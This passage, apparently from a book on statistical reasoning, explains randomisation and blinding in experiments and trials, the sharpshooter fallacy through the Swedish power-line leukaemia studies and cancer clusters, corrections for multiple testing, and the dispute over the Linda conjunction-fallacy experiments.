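Mesmer had proposed a trial that would have addressed the second question. In 1780 he invited the Paris Faculty of Medicine to choose 24 patients and divide them by lot into two groups of 12, one for him and one for conventional doctors. Drawing lots would prevent later arguments about differences in age, temperament or symptoms. The Faculty refused without discussing the proposal's merits. The trial would have shown which group did better, but it could not have separated the effects of the fluid from those of imagination, because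 all the patients would have known who was treating them.

### Shuffled cards

A century later, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow used chance to keep an experimental subject from knowing which change to expect. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), they asked whether there is a difference in pressure so small that people cannot sense it at all. One of them rested a finger on a device attached to a postal scale. The other either added a small weight and then removed it or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which.

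A subject who noticed a habit in the operator's choices could do well without feeling anything. The operator therefore shuffled a pack of 25 red and black cards and let the colour of each card decide the order of the changes, while a screen hid his movements. Peirce and Jastrow said this ruled out "psychological guessing" of the operator's choice. They knew a shuffled pack sometimes produces a long run of one colour, which might confuse the subject, but a subject who knew there would be no long runs could use that to guess.

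The cards did not entirely prevent guessing. Each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, and Jastrow found that he had unconsciously kept count and let the count influence his answers. In a pack of 13 red cards and 12 black ones, for example, if 11 of the first 17 are red, six of the last eight must be black, so a subject who expects black for the rest of the pack will be right three times out of four. Peirce reported no confidence in his answer in 706 of his 1,125 trials, yet he was right in 62 per cent of those. The two men concluded that there is no fixed threshold.

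### Fisher's argument from the soil

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, had a different reason for using chance. In 1919 he joined the agricultural research station at Rothamsted, where the main obstacle was uneven soil. Researchers there had once sown an acre of apparently uniform land with wheat, treated it all alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Fisher (1932) reports in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* that the yield ranged from about 27 to about 37 bushels an acre across the field. A difference of a few bushels an acre between two fertilisers could therefore be due entirely to the soil.

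The usual remedy was to give each fertiliser several plots. The experimenter could then see how much the yield varied between plots with the same fertiliser, and judge whether the difference between fertilisers was larger than that variation would produce. But this works only if the other causes of variation, such as the soil, differ as much between plots with the same fertiliser as between plots with different ones. A regular layout may coincide with a pattern in the soil, and then the estimate of error will be wrong by an unknown amount.

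Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, demonstrated random assignment on 20 strips of mangolds, a root crop, which had all been treated the same way. He assigned five imaginary treatments by chance, with each appearing once in every block of five neighbouring strips. Since the treatments did not exist, any difference between them was error, and he could compare the estimated error of a single strip, 88.7, with the true figure, 92.0. He admitted that a regular order, A B C D E followed by E D C B A and so on, would have made the actual errors smaller in this field, but the experimenter would have had no reliable way of knowing how small they were.

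In a note on *The arrangement of field experiments*, his 1926 paper for farmers and researchers, Fisher named two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of error, which he said experimenters had tended to confuse. Randomisation serves the second. His friend William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published as "Student", thought Fisher was giving up too much precision, and argued until his death in 1937 that a well-balanced regular layout gains more in precision than it loses in theoretical validity. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, sides with Gosset on the layout they argued about most, and points out that Fisher never properly explained what to do when randomisation happens to produce an obviously bad arrangement, such as one fertiliser on all the best land. Dividing the field into blocks makes this less likely, since every treatment is then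 used in each part of the field.

### The lady tasting tea

Fisher's best-known explanation of randomisation is in a chapter of *The Design of Experiments* (1935), later reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four that had the milk poured first.

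She could choose four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each set of four can be chosen in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 different sets, only one of which is completely right.

| Milk-first cups she identifies | Number of sets | Chance by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

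A perfect score has a p-value of 1/70, well below the conventional 5 per cent. Three right out of four is weak evidence, since someone with no ability will do at least that well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24 per cent. Only a perfect score passes, so a lady who claims just to be right more often than not could easily fail even if her claim is true. With 12 cups, six of each kind, she could mix up one cup of each kind and still pass, because a guesser does that well in only 37 of 924 cases. With six cups, a guesser would get a perfect score one time in 20.

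The figure of 1 in 70 assumes that a person with no ability is equally likely to be right with any of the 70 sets. The experimenter cannot ensure this by making the cups identical in every other way, because the china varies in thickness, the tea gets stronger as it stands, and the last cup is cooler than the first. Fisher's solution was to accept these differences and randomise which cups get the milk first. Suppose the lady always prefers thin china, so that everyone can predict which four cups she will pick. A random draw has only one chance in 70 of having put the milk first in exactly those four.

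Randomisation deals with differences that exist before treatment, but its guarantee does not cover differences that the experimenter introduces along with the treatment. If all the milk-first cups also contained sugar, a lady who could not taste the order would still sort the cups correctly into two groups by sweetness. She would then have an even chance of naming the groups the right way round, so her chance of a perfect score would be 35 in 70. Random order gives no protection, because the sugar goes wherever the treatment goes. In a medical trial, the patient's and the doctor's knowledge that the patient has received the new drug goes with the drug in the same way. Blinding is meant to deal with the expectations that this knowledge creates.

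### Streptomycin

Scientists in the United States discovered the antibiotic streptomycin in 1944, and it soon showed promise against tuberculosis. In some forms of the disease almost every untreated patient died, so any treated patients who survived were evidence for the drug. But *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* explains that the common form, tuberculosis of the lungs, had many stages that responded differently to treatment. Doctors therefore needed a comparison group to judge the drug's effect on this form.

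The British Medical Research Council organised a trial of streptomycin with the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. The trial included 107 patients with acute disease in both lungs. Of these, 55 received streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone. Hill drew up a series of random numbers for each sex at each hospital. The assignments went into sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number, and staff opened an envelope only after admitting a patient to the trial.

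Many earlier trials had given the new treatment to every second patient. If patients arrive in no particular order, alternation should produce similar groups too, but the doctor always knows which treatment comes next. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* describes how this knowledge can affect what the doctor tells a patient about the trial, or how readily the doctor asks the patient to join. A random list has the same weakness if the doctor can see it in advance, for example on the office wall.

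Doctors who know which treatment is next can badly bias a trial by steering a small share of the patients. For example, a trial of a useless drug might have two groups of 60 patients, each with 30 severe cases, of whom 40 per cent die, and 30 mild cases, of whom 10 per cent die. Each group will have about 15 deaths. But if doctors hold back ten severe cases when the drug is next and enter them when it is not, and do the reverse with ten mild cases, the drug group will have 20 severe and 40 mild cases and about 12 deaths, while the other group will have about 18. The useless drug will appear to cut deaths by a third. Doctors who wanted the sickest patients to have the new drug would instead make it look harmful.

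In *The Clinical Trial* (1952), Hill gave three reasons for randomisation. It keeps doctors' likes and dislikes, conscious or not, out of the make-up of the groups. It protects against overcorrection by doctors who know they may be biased. It also prevents critics from saying that the investigators' preferences produced the result. Fisher had wanted a valid estimate of error, whereas Hill mainly wanted to take the choice away from the doctor. Random numbers do this only if nobody can see the next number in advance.

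The streptomycin trial was only partly blind. One of its organisers recalls in *A change in scientific approach* that the committee decided against placebo injections, so patients and their doctors knew who was receiving the drug. But two radiologists and a clinician read the X-rays independently, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They found considerable improvement in 28 of the 55 streptomycin patients and 4 of the other 52.

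After six months, 7 per cent of the streptomycin patients and 27 per cent of the others had died, according to The Clinical Times. That is 4 deaths among 55 patients and 14 among 52. The tea-tasting calculation applies here too. If streptomycin made no difference, the same 18 people would have died whichever group they were in, and chance alone would have divided them between the groups. Randomly dividing 107 patients into groups of 55 and 52 puts four or fewer of those 18 in the larger group about 0.6 per cent of the time. The figure is approximate because Hill randomised separately by hospital and sex. Nobody's expectations could affect the count of deaths, though patients who knew they were on the new drug might have received better care in other ways.

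### How much bias the precautions prevent

Researchers have tried to measure the bias from poor concealment by comparing trials of the same treatment. Kenneth Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses. They measured benefit by the odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit by 41 per cent on average. Jelena Savović and colleagues (2012) later pooled almost 2,000 trials and found an exaggeration of only about 7 per cent where concealment was inadequate or unclear. The bias was mainly in outcomes that require judgement, with little sign of it in deaths.

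Comparisons between trials can mislead, because investigators who are careless about envelopes may be careless about other things, and their trials may be smaller or have different patients. The effect of blind assessment is easier to isolate, because two people can assess the same patient. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists assessed each patient, and only one of them knew the treatment. John Noseworthy and colleagues (1994) reported that one treatment appeared to work only according to the neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received.

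Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36 per cent. A treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, would appear to have one of 0.51. Misclassifying a few patients in each trial was enough to produce this bias.

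The MetaBLIND study, published by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues in 2020, seemed to contradict this. It compared blinded with unblinded trials in 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, odds ratios in trials with unblinded assessors were on average 1.01 times those in trials with blinded assessors (95 per cent interval 0.86 to 1.18). For patient-reported outcomes, odds ratios in trials with unblinded patients were on average 0.91 times those in trials with blinded patients (0.61 to 1.34). Neither figure shows a clear average effect of blinding.

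The result for patients is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, since the interval includes both a large exaggeration and a large underestimate. The result for assessors is a stronger challenge, because an average ratio of 0.64 lies well outside its interval. Part of the explanation may be that MetaBLIND compared different trials, so differences in patients, doses or quality could have hidden the effect of blinding. Some trials described as blind may also not have been blind in practice, as when a drug's side effects reveal who is taking it. Hróbjartsson's trials compared assessments of the same patients, which avoids the problem of differences between trials, but they may not be typical, because investigators are most likely to pay for two sets of assessors when they already suspect that knowing the treatment will affect the judgement.

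The two studies also bear on different questions. Hróbjartsson's is better evidence that knowing the treatment can distort an assessor's judgement, though the distortion varied greatly between trials and sometimes went against the new treatment. MetaBLIND gives reason not to assume that every unblinded trial exaggerates by a standard amount. Subtracting 36 per cent from the result of each one would often correct an error that was not there. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommended that trials continue to use blinding while other researchers try to replicate their result.

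## Cancer near Swedish power lines: the sharpshooter fallacy

People commit the sharpshooter fallacy when they find a pattern in the data and then treat it as if they had predicted it. Neither blinding nor randomisation prevents this. The name comes from a story about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target round each bullet hole and shows the neighbours what look like perfect shots.

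The American epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman used the story in a 1977 paper on Hodgkin's disease, in a passage quoted in Barry Popik's *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*. Researchers had reported dramatic clusters of leukaemia after noticing two or more cases in one place, then choosing the area and period that best outlined them. Grufferman wrote that such clusters show that cases can occur close together, but not whether this reflects anything more than chance. Researchers make the same mistake when they choose an analysis after seeing its result, and investigators make it when they collect suspicious events around one suspect.

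The sharpshooter story predates the Texan version. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* finds it in an 1866 book by the English logician John Venn, and contrasts it with Cicero's remark that anyone who shoots all day will sometimes hit the mark. Cicero's archer makes many attempts at a fixed target, which is the problem of multiple comparisons, whereas the sharpshooter needs only one shot because he paints the target afterwards.

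### Flying bombs on London

During the German flying-bomb attacks of the Second World War, many people believed that the bombs fell on London in clusters. Clarke (1946), an actuary, tested this belief in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting the bombs in each. There were 537 in all, or about 0.93 per square.

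If each bomb was equally likely to land in any square, regardless of where the others fell, the expected number of squares with exactly k bombs is

576 × e^(−m) × m^k / k!,

where m is the average of 0.93 and e is about 2.718. This formula is the Poisson distribution.

| Bombs in the square | Squares expected by chance | Squares counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
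| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

The two columns are very close, and Clarke's p-value was 0.88, so chance easily explains the small differences between them. Clustering would have produced too many empty squares and too many heavily bombed ones, with too few in between.

Each square had a 1.5 per cent chance of being hit by four or more bombs, so about nine of the 576 squares should have been hit that often by chance, and eight were. People living in one of the eight could easily believe that someone was aiming at them. Feller, in *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, used Clarke's table to show that randomness looks like clustering "to the untrained eye".

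Clarke had picked an area where the average density of hits hardly varied, so the result does not mean that all of London faced the same risk. Shaw and Shaw (2019) repeated the count in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, using wartime maps of bomb damage. They found an equally good match in a rectangle of the same size, but fewer hits per square kilometre in north London.

### Leukaemia and magnetic fields

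The current in a power line produces a magnetic field. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper published the first study to suggest a link between childhood cancer and such fields in the home. Feychting and Ahlbom tested the idea with Swedish records in *Magnetic fields and cancer in people residing near Swedish high voltage power lines* (1992), and published the results for children a year later in *Magnetic fields and cancer in children residing near Swedish high-voltage power lines*.

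Feychting and Ahlbom started with everyone under 16 who had lived within 300 metres of one of Sweden's 220 or 400 kilovolt lines between 1960 and 1985. The national cancer registry listed 142 cancer cases in this group, including 39 leukaemias and 33 tumours of the brain and nervous system. For comparison, they chose 558 other children from the group at random. In a case-control study like this one, researchers check whether the children with the disease were more likely than the others to have been exposed.

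The researchers measured the fields in the children's homes and calculated past fields from the distance to the line, its layout and records of its load. Using the calculated fields for the year closest to diagnosis, they estimated that children in homes with at least 0.2 microtesla had 2.7 times the leukaemia risk of children in the weakest fields (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 6.3). When they raised the cut-off to 0.3 microtesla, the estimate rose to 3.8 (1.4 to 9.3). They found no link with brain tumours, lymphoma or all childhood cancers combined.

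The intervals are wide because very few children lived in strong fields. *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Ahlbom, Day and colleagues, 2000) later regrouped the Swedish data with a cut-off of 0.4 microtesla. Five of 36 children with leukaemia (14 per cent) had lived in fields that strong, compared with 20 of 508 children without it (4 per cent). If the fields made no difference, we would expect one or two of the 36 to have lived in them, so the excess was three or four children.

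### Eight hundred risk ratios

The Frontline documentary *Currents of Fear*, broadcast on American public television in 1995, compared the Swedish study to the Texas sharpshooter. Critics had found nearly 800 risk ratios in the full Swedish report. If magnetic fields had no effect, 800 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level would still give about 40 significant results on average, half suggesting that power lines cause cancer and half that they prevent it. One critic said some of the report's figures, taken alone, would suggest that power lines protect children from leukaemia.

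The study has since become a stock example of the fallacy, but most of the popular account is wrong. In that account, the researchers checked people near power lines for more than 800 illnesses and found that one, childhood leukaemia, was four times as common as among people living further away. The study covered only cancer, and in adults only leukaemia and brain tumours. The 800 were risk ratios, many of them for the same disease with different measures of exposure, dates or cut-offs. The comparison group also lived near the lines, mostly in weaker fields. Feychting and Ahlbom set out to test whether these fields raise the risk of childhood cancer, as earlier studies had suggested.

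Frontline also claimed that the published article focused only on the strongest positive ratios. But the abstract gives the estimate of 2.7 before the estimate of 3.8 and reports that the other cancers showed no link.

Microwave News' *The Science and Politics of the EMF Puzzle*, a fierce attack on the programme, included the researchers' defence. Ahlbom said epidemiologists have to run many analyses to see whether the results are consistent. David Savitz, who had led one of the earlier studies, called the number of analyses a strength. They were right that calculating 800 ratios is not a mistake in itself. A real effect should appear in several related analyses, and readers can check this only if the researchers publish those analyses.

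Feychting and Ahlbom found a link between leukaemia and the calculated past fields, but not between leukaemia and the fields measured in homes at the time of the study. They had a good reason to trust the calculations more, since a measurement taken years after a child fell ill may not reflect what the child was exposed to. But a sceptic could reply that they might have found an equally good reason to trust the measurements if those had shown the link. A plan written before the analysis would have answered this objection, and the critics in the documentary wanted epidemiologists to make such plans.

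### Correcting for many tests

If each of n independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance that none of them gives one is 0.95^n. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95^n.

With 20 tests this is 64 per cent, and with 100 it is over 99 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, in which researchers divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, they accept a result only if its p-value is 0.005 or less. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so ten tests at 0.5 per cent have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing any false alarm. This holds even if the tests overlap. The inequality is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, and statisticians later applied it to multiple comparisons.

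The drawback is that researchers miss many real effects. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure for researchers who can accept a few false alarms if most of their findings are real. Suppose researchers compare the rates of ten cancers in two towns and rank the p-values from smallest to largest. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for each p-value is its rank multiplied by 0.05/10.

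| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | all above 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

Without correction, six of the ten results are significant. Only the first passes Bonferroni. For Benjamini-Hochberg, the researchers find the largest p-value that is within its limit, here the fourth, and accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value. They therefore accept four results, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is over its limit.

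The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted results that are false, at or below 5 per cent. It guarantees this for independent tests and for some kinds of related tests. The limit applies to the average over many uses, so the share in any one study may be much higher, and the researchers cannot tell which results are false.

Both methods depend on the number of tests, which can decide whether the Swedish result counts as significant. With the cut-off at 0.3 microtesla, the p-value for the trend in leukaemia risk was 0.005. This is significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to ten tests, but not for more. For 800 tests, the limit would be about 0.00006. Correcting for all 800 would be too strict, because the same few dozen children with leukaemia appear in many of the ratios, and overlapping ratios tend to rise and fall together. But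 treating the result as a single test would be too lenient, because a different cancer, measure or cut-off might have produced the headline instead.

### Cournot's warning

Feychting and Ahlbom at least published their long report. Often only the investigator knows how many comparisons came before the one in print. The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1843 in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, using the example of births, of which slightly more than half are boys. A statistician can compare the share of boys in town and country, or among children born in and out of wedlock, and can go on dividing births by the parents' age, occupation, wealth or religion without end. As the divisions multiply, it becomes more likely that at least one will show a marked difference by chance alone.

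Suppose that chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed only once in 1,000 times. This is good evidence if the researcher chose beforehand how to divide the data, but by Cournot's reckoning, a researcher who found the division after long trial and error may be wrong 999 times in 1,000. A reader cannot tell which happened, because "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces". Without knowing the number of tests, the reader cannot apply the Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

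Sometimes even the investigator does not know how many possibilities were considered. People who look for clusters on a map take in many possible areas, shapes and periods at a glance, without counting them or noticing that they have rejected any.

Cournot thought the reader must then judge how natural the division was. If the share of boys differs between births in the first and second halves of the year, the difference may well be real, since temperature, diet and work vary with the seasons and could affect conception. If it differs between odd and even days of the month, somebody has probably tried many divisions. This judgement works like a prior probability, but Cournot did not believe anyone could measure it. For example, everyone might agree that Paris is unusual enough to study separately, but people would disagree about Corsica.

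He was firmer about cases where more data are available, arguing that if the difference between odd and even days persists in a new series of births, people must accept it, however bizarre it seems. One division out of thousands could easily look striking by chance, but it would be extraordinary for the same one to look striking again in the new series. The investigator is now testing only one pattern, so the number tried in the first series no longer matters.

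### New data on power lines

Ahlbom and colleagues' analysis in 2000 was partly a test of this kind. They pooled nine studies from Europe, North America and New Zealand, covering 3,247 children with leukaemia and 10,400 without. To avoid the charge of dredging the data, they settled the main analyses in advance, before several of the studies had reported their results. Below 0.4 microtesla they found little or no extra risk. Fewer than 1 per cent of the children were exposed to 0.4 microtesla or more, and their risk was about double (2.00, confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13, p = 0.002).

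The nine studies included the Swedish one, so not all of the data were new. But Ahlbom and colleagues give the number of exposed cases in each study and the number expected if the fields had no effect, so readers can exclude the Swedish study.

| | Children with leukaemia in fields of 0.4 microtesla or more | Number expected if fields had no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish study | 5 | 1.5 |
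| Three other studies with calculated fields | 3 | 2.9 |
| Five studies with measured fields | 36 | 20.1 |

Outside Sweden, then, the excess comes entirely from studies that measured fields in people's homes. Families had to agree to these measurements, and in the American study, which contributed more than half of the excess, the participating families of healthy children tended to be better off than those of sick children. In Britain, poorer areas tended to have somewhat stronger fields. If poorer families with healthy children were less willing to take part, the comparison group would have had too few homes with strong fields, and leukaemia would have looked linked to the fields even if they were harmless. The studies that calculated fields used population registers and largely avoided this problem, but three cases are too few to settle the question.

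Later data have weakened the link. *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (2010) combined seven studies published after 2000 and gave an odds ratio of 1.44 (0.88 to 2.36) at 0.3 microtesla and above. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (2022) combined four newer studies, with almost 25,000 cases, and gave an odds ratio of 1.01 at 0.4 microtesla and above. Combining these two analyses with an earlier one gives 1.45 (0.95 to 2.20). The researchers could not say whether the effect had truly disappeared or whether chance or differences in method explained the decline.

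Some reviews still report a clear association. *Exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer*, a 2021 meta-analysis, gives an odds ratio of 1.72 (1.25 to 2.35) at 0.4 microtesla. But combining new studies with old ones is a weaker test than using the new studies alone, because the combined result includes the findings that first suggested the link. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, notes that the association has weakened in studies since 2000.

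Laboratory work gives little reason to expect an effect. Ahlbom and colleagues cite four experiments in which animals spent their whole lives in magnetic fields of up to 2,000 microtesla, with no sign that the fields cause leukaemia or related cancers. On present evidence, the fields probably do not cause childhood leukaemia, though nobody has ruled out a small risk in the strongest ones. Bias in who took part is a better explanation for the doubled risk in the 2000 analysis than chance, which was the critics' explanation in 1995.

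### When residents report a cancer cluster

Frontline also followed a group of mothers in Omaha, Nebraska, who had listed 11 children with cancer within a mile of an electrical substation and marked cases on a map. Their part of the city appeared to have two to three times the usual amount of cancer, and power lines ran all through it. But only three of the cases on the map were within 300 feet of a line, and a line's field is tiny beyond that distance. Another crowded district a few miles away also had power lines but fewer than half the expected number of cases.

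Some neighbourhoods will always have high cancer rates by chance, and the people who live in them do not see all the neighbourhoods without an excess. Bondy, in *Epidemiological Approaches for Assessing Reports of Cancer Clusters and Environmental Exposures*, points out that an excess with a 1 per cent probability should occur in about 50 of every 5,000 neighbourhoods.

Most reported clusters therefore turn out not to be real. Tim Aldrich took charge of cluster inquiries at North Carolina's cancer registry in 1988, and his team investigated nearly 500 reports. Only five were real clusters (Benowitz, 2008, *Busting Cancer Clusters*). Finding the cause of a cluster is even harder. Alan Bender of the Minnesota health department said that the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such investigations and learned little that prevented cancer.

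The clear exceptions usually involve a rare cancer and heavy exposure to something harmful. In Libby, Montana, several people developed mesothelioma, a rare cancer, from mining waste that contained asbestos. In Cappadocia, Turkey, villagers who built their houses from a harmful local stone developed the same cancer, and so did their sheep. Thyroid cancer rose among young people exposed to fallout from Chernobyl. Some of the clearest cases come from factories, because workers share a known exposure and investigators don't have to draw a boundary on a map. Among workers who cleaned reactors containing vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, the risk of a rare liver cancer was over 200 times the normal level.

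An excess can be so large that the number of possible patterns hardly matters. In Fallon, Nevada, 16 children developed acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in 2000 and 2001, when the expected number was 0.3. By Clarke's formula, the probability of 16 or more cases is about 1.5 in 10^22. Multiplying that by a billion, to allow for all the other towns and periods that might have caught someone's attention, still gives less than one in a trillion. Something other than chance must have connected the cases. Federal investigators tested the town's air, water and soil, and residents' blood and urine, but found no single cause. Bondy thinks a virus was probably responsible, since Fallon has thousands of visitors.

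Most American states now have a standard procedure for these reports. The health department collects the types of cancer and each patient's age, address and date of diagnosis, then uses the cancer registry to compare the number of cases with the number expected. It is more likely to investigate further if the cases are of the same or related cancers, occurred within a short time, are several times more numerous than expected and have a plausible environmental cause. Few reports reach the federal government. Aldrich also found that people worry less when the department publishes local cancer rates than when it refuses to investigate.

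If the excess is real, the next step is to test a suspected cause in a way that does not depend on the outline of the cluster. In Woburn, Massachusetts, doctors diagnosed 21 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1986. Industrial waste had contaminated some of the town's wells. The biostatistician Marvin Zelen and a colleague, helped by hundreds of local volunteers, worked out which families had received water from the contaminated wells, and when. Children who drank this water had a higher risk of leukaemia than other children in the town. Some experts at first dismissed the findings and challenged Zelen's methods.

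## The Linda problem and the hot hand: two disputed errors

People who see a cause behind a chance cluster of cancers are mistaken about what randomness looks like. In 1985 three psychologists argued that basketball fans make a similar mistake when they believe that players have hot streaks. Most researchers accepted this for about 30 years, until two economists found a bias in the psychologists' calculation. One of the psychologists, Amos Tversky, had also worked with Daniel Kahneman on the Linda problem, and critics say the experimenters were wrong there too. The criticism of the basketball study was correct, but the case against the Linda study is much weaker.

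### Linda the bank teller

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller who is also an active feminist.

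Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose that 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. At most 5 can be feminist bank tellers, and if one of the tellers is not a feminist, only 4 are. This is the conjunction rule. For any A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

People can apply this rule without doing arithmetic or knowing any probabilities, so it is much easier to follow than Bayes' rule. Yet 89 per cent of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, an error called the conjunction fallacy. So did 90 per cent of graduate and medical students who had taken statistics, and 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses.

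Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by representativeness, or judgement by resemblance, as they had with the engineers and lawyers. They asked another 88 students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembles the typical member of each group. Most put the feminist first, then the feminist bank teller, then the bank teller. The average rankings for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98. Adding a detail that suits Linda makes the description more like her, but cannot make it more probable. When participants knew only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost all followed the rule.

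Doctors made the same error about patients. In one of five problems, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very seldom causes partial paralysis. Across the five problems, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors' answers ranked a typical and an unusual symptom together as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the conjunction rule when they could compare the two statements directly. When people did not, the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the rule obvious.

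| Task | People | Broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

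They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. The first argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent of the students found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

### What participants may have understood

Someone who reads "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may reasonably take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, ranking the feminist bank teller as more probable is not an error. This may explain some of the responses, since fewer people ranked her higher when the shorter statement said "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", though more than half still did.

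The excluding reading cannot arise when people see only one of the two statements. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations, and averaged 0.47 per cent. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could have taken the question to mean a break without an invasion.

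The word "probable" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech it can mean "plausible", and it may well be more plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that participants have good reason to choose such a meaning. Listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were only about the logic of "and".

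Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the German word for "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "certainty". Fifteen students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation. But the students had already ranked the statements, so some may have explained the word to suit their answers. The word's ambiguity also cannot explain the bets, because someone choosing a bet wants to win it, whatever "probable" means.

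Far fewer people make this error when asked for counts instead of percentages or probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did so. That share fell to 11 per cent when people also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Klaus Fiedler found a similar effect with Linda in 1988. When people ranked probabilities, 91 per cent broke the rule, compared with 22 per cent when they estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

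Gerd Gigerenzer thought this was a serious problem for the idea that people judge by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist just as much when the question is about 100 women. Kahneman and Tversky answered that counts make it easier to see that one group contains the other, much as natural frequencies do in the mammography problem. People may still begin with resemblance and then correct themselves. If so, the error should return when they cannot compare the two groups.

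In 1996 they tested this on Stanford students, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some students estimated both how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 64 per cent of them obeyed the rule. Other students estimated only one of the two numbers, and those asked about feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher figures than those asked about bank tellers.

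### Two opponents run an experiment together

Ralph Hertwig attributed that result instead to the ambiguity of "and". "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Hertwig gave each phrase to a different group of 30 students and asked how many of 1,000 women like Linda it described. The average was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

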